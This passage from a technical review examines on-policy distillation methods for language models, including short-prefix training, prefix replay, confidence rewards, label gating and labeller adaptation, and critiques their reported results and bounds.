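Shorter runs reduce how far the learner can drift. Under the bound from imitation loss, cutting a run from 2,000 tokens to 100 divides the maximum rise in $\eta$ by 20 if the loss per token stays the same. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) stop each training response after 100 tokens in *Less is More*.

In one pairing of learner and labeller, the labeller solved 65.3% of the MATH500 problems from the start, but only 51.8% when it continued from the learner's first 300 tokens. The learner alone solved 51.0%. Its responses averaged about 990 tokens, so the labeller lost nearly all its advantage within the first third of a typical response. Training on only the first 100 tokens of each response raised the learner to 65.9%, compared with 62.4% for whole responses, and cut the time per update from 194 seconds to 8.

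The contrast was greatest in a pair of models from different generations. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 labeller and Qwen2.5-14B as the learner, training on whole responses lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 5.4% at best, while training on only short openings raised it to 75.2%. Few responses end within 100 tokens, so stopping early also keeps most end tokens out of training. Some of the benefit may come from avoiding the end-token penalty that Zhang and colleagues found.

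The KL at later positions fell by 30–40%, although the learner wasn't trained on them directly. Zu and colleagues also found less mismatch along the rest of the response after training on its first fifth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the opening sets a plan and the remaining text carries it out. Their learner also had fewer steps in which to go wrong, because its median response was about 380 tokens, compared with 860 before training and 1,530 after training on whole responses.

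Early stopping didn't always help. Qwen3-1.7B ended at 69.2%, where it had started, though training on whole responses lowered its score to 65.9%. When the team updated all the weights instead of a small added set, training on whole responses did better in one of two pairs, by 58.2% to 56.2%. The cutoff also has to suit the models. One learner from Google's Gemma family was stable with 50 tokens but not with 100. Zhou and colleagues didn't test long tasks, and they cite a concurrent study in which training on short openings did no better than training on whole responses for learners that had not yet acquired reasoning behaviour.

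### Replaying the labeller's runs

When a learner uses tools, its mistakes also change what the tools return. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called ReOPD, which trains the learner inside recordings of the labeller's runs. A program replays the recorded actions and tool outputs up to some step. The learner then writes its own action for that step, and the labeller gives next-token probabilities at each position in it. The action is never executed, so the next training example also starts from a recording.

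Training samples early steps more often, choosing step $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$. In a five-step run, the first step gets 43% of the training and the last gets 6%. Training requires no tool calls, and each rollout is at least four times faster than in ordinary on-policy distillation.

For a 4-billion-parameter learner solving mathematics problems with Python, replay raised the average score over six benchmarks from 55.1% to 57.2% when the labeller was the same size. The average rose from 51.0% to 53.7% with an 8-billion-parameter labeller, and from 51.1% to 52.5% with a 30-billion-parameter one. In separate search tasks, the two methods differed by only 0.1 points.

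Liao and colleagues say the gains from replay are largest when the labeller is far ahead of the learner, but their accuracy figures suggest the opposite. When the labeller led by 4.9, 10.5 and 17.7 points before distillation, replay added 2.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points respectively. Another test supports their explanation better. They kept the same 8-billion-parameter labeller but replayed runs from different models. The labeller's own runs produced the best learner, ahead of runs from larger or stronger models, which suggests that labels are most useful in states the labeller itself tends to reach.

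They also bound the gap between the training loss and an ideal loss that uses perfect targets on the learner's own states. If training draws its states from a distribution $\rho$, the gap at each step is at most

$$2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_S,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\epsilon_T],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, $d_S$ the learner's visited-state distribution, $B$ the largest possible ideal loss and $\epsilon_T$ the error from using the labeller's target instead of a perfect one. Training on the learner's states removes the first term, while replay is meant to reduce the second. Liao and colleagues conclude that training should balance the two.

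The bound doesn't generally support that conclusion. If the losses against both targets lie between 0 and $B$, then $\epsilon_T$ is at most $B$. Moving a share $m$ of the training to other states raises the first term by $2Bm$ and lowers the second by at most $Bm$, so the bound is always smallest when all the training is on the learner's own states. Replay can lower the bound only when the loss against the labeller's target is extreme, which can happen with reverse KL when the labeller gives almost no probability to a token that the learner uses.

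Early stopping and replay also leave the learner without corrections in the states these methods avoid, and the learner may still reach those states in use. In the three-state chain, off-track training lowered the true error even though some of the labels were wrong. In *SOD*, dropping every label after the first failed tool call made the learner worse. Avoiding unfamiliar states makes most sense when their labels are mostly wrong or when the learner will rarely reach them.

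### Steering towards confident labels

The confidence reward in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, called Lookahead Group Reward, applies at positions where the learner is unsure of the next token:

1. A program takes the learner's eight most likely next tokens.
2. It adds each one to the text in turn and records the labeller's peak probability at the following position.
3. It subtracts the average of the eight peaks from each peak and divides by their standard deviation.
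4. Training adds the result, as a reward, to the usual reverse-KL score.

As printed, the loss formula adds the reward to a quantity that training minimises, which would penalise confidence. The labeller's confidence rose during training, so the experiments presumably subtracted the reward instead.

Over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter learner's average by 2.57 points, from 45.78% to 48.35%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter learner's by 1.61 points. The benefit depended on response length. With a training limit of 3,000 tokens, the smaller learner did worse with the reward on all three years of AIME problems. With a limit of 39,000, it did better on all three, by an average of 4.2 points over plain distillation. But plain distillation had declined at that length, and the gain over plain distillation at its best length was 1.9 points.

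The reward never uses a correct answer, so it can lead the learner to states where the labeller is wrong. Suppose one candidate token leads to a state where the labeller gives 60% to a correct continuation, and another leads to a state where it gives 99% to a wrong one. If these are the only two candidates, the first gets a normalised reward of −1 and the second gets +1. Probabilities of 98% and 99% would give the same rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

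At the weight used in the main experiments, the best policy for the combined score multiplies the odds of the token that leads into the blind spot by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the labeller gave that token 20% and the safe token 80%, the learner would learn to choose the one leading into the blind spot 65% of the time.

The paper argues that a high peak indicates familiar text, but its inequality doesn't establish this. The inequality shows only that the peak can fall by at most a constant times the text's distance from what is familiar to the labeller. A large fall is therefore evidence of unfamiliar text, but unfamiliar text could still have a high peak.

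The paper acknowledges that the reward may work less well with poorly calibrated labellers or very unfamiliar text. The learner's repetitive answers at a reward weight of 10 are an example of what can go wrong. The gains measured at a weight of 1 show that confidence was a useful guide on average for these models and tasks, but not that it was safe in the states where the labeller was wrong.

### Leaving out unreliable labels

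A gate removes or down-weights labels that seem unreliable, without restricting which states the learner visits. In the three-state chain, a perfect gate would keep the correct off-track labels and drop the wrong ones, which would cut the true error to 5.7%. A gate that kept the wrong labels and dropped the correct ones would raise the error to 35.9%, which is worse than with no off-track training. A gate based on confidence could do this if the labeller were more confident in its wrong labels than in its correct ones.

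*Verify Before You Distill* (2026) uses checked answers instead. For each problem, the labeller writes several solutions and a program calculates the share that are correct. If the share reaches a threshold, the learner trains on the labeller's token probabilities. Otherwise, it trains by reinforcement learning on whether its own answers are correct. Song and Zheng report that, in the experiments, confidence did not consistently predict reliability across mathematics and code. They also report that setting the threshold too high reduced performance, because it discards useful labels along with bad ones.

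A few test solutions can misclassify a problem. If the labeller solves a problem 30% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at least two of four attempts succeed and the problem passes a threshold of one half. A more serious limitation for drift is that the labeller starts every attempt from the problem, not from the learner's text, so the check can approve a labeller that fails only after the learner's mistakes.

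Wang and colleagues train on the learner's whole response if its final answer is correct. Otherwise, they train only on the opening section, up to where they estimate that the labels start to deteriorate. This method checks states the learner actually reached, but it discards later labels that might have taught the learner to recover.

### Preparing the labeller

Better labels in unfamiliar states would reduce $\eta$ without keeping the learner out of those states. *Meet Students Where They Are* trains the labeller to provide them before distillation, using a method called Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation. The learner writes four responses to each problem, and a program picks one at random and cuts it off at a point between 1% and 90% of its length. The labeller continues from the cut and receives a reward if the final answer is correct. Training updates the labeller only on its own continuation,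 so it can abandon the learner's reasoning. Its weights then stay fixed while it labels new responses.

The table gives the learner's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Two control labellers received the same amount of reinforcement learning but started every solution from the problem.

| Labeller | Learner before distillation | After, with original labeller | After, with labeller trained from the problem | After, with labeller trained on learner's prefixes |
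|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 31.5% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.6% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| JustRL-1.5B | 29.6% | 42.0% | – | 42.8% |

Extra training alone explains little of the gain with Qwen3-4B but most of it with the 7-billion-parameter labeller. The paper reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals and warns against relying on the 0.8-point difference in the last row. It also reports no tests with prefixes from other models, so the benefit may come partly from practice at continuing any long, unfinished solution.

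The adaptation reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 61.0% to 54.4% when it worked from the start of a problem, so its labels may have become worse near the beginning of responses. The method also requires problems with checkable answers.

Distillation changes the learner, so prefixes collected beforehand gradually go out of date. A second round with fresh prefixes raised the first learner from 35.3% to 36.6%, but both models also received more training, and there was no equally long run with an unchanged labeller for comparison. Song and Zheng describe a method, SCOUT, that periodically retrains the labeller on prefixes from the evolving learner. This means the labeller again changes during training, but checked answers give it an outside standard, which copying the learner's weights into it would not.

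### Correcting labels from outside

A reference expert can correct a wrong label instead of just removing it. If the learner in the three-state chain learned from corrected labels to return from B as reliably as from R, visits to B would fall from 16.4% to 0.2%, and the true error from 18.0% to 2.2%.

Adding a few expert labels to DAgger's dataset may not limit the drift. If the expert corrects 5% of the examples from B and the other 95% still carry the label "stay", each correction needs more than 19 times the normal weight to outweigh them. Deleting the old labels from similar states would avoid the need for such weights, but someone would have to define "similar" broadly enough to remove the wrong labels and narrowly enough to keep the correct ones outside the blind spot.

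Program-checked answers are cheaper than expert checks but don't show which label is wrong. Expert checks can, but each wrong label found costs more as errors become rarer. Finding 30 wrong labels by random sampling takes about 180 checks when the error rate $\eta$ is 16.4% and about 6,000 when it is 0.5%.
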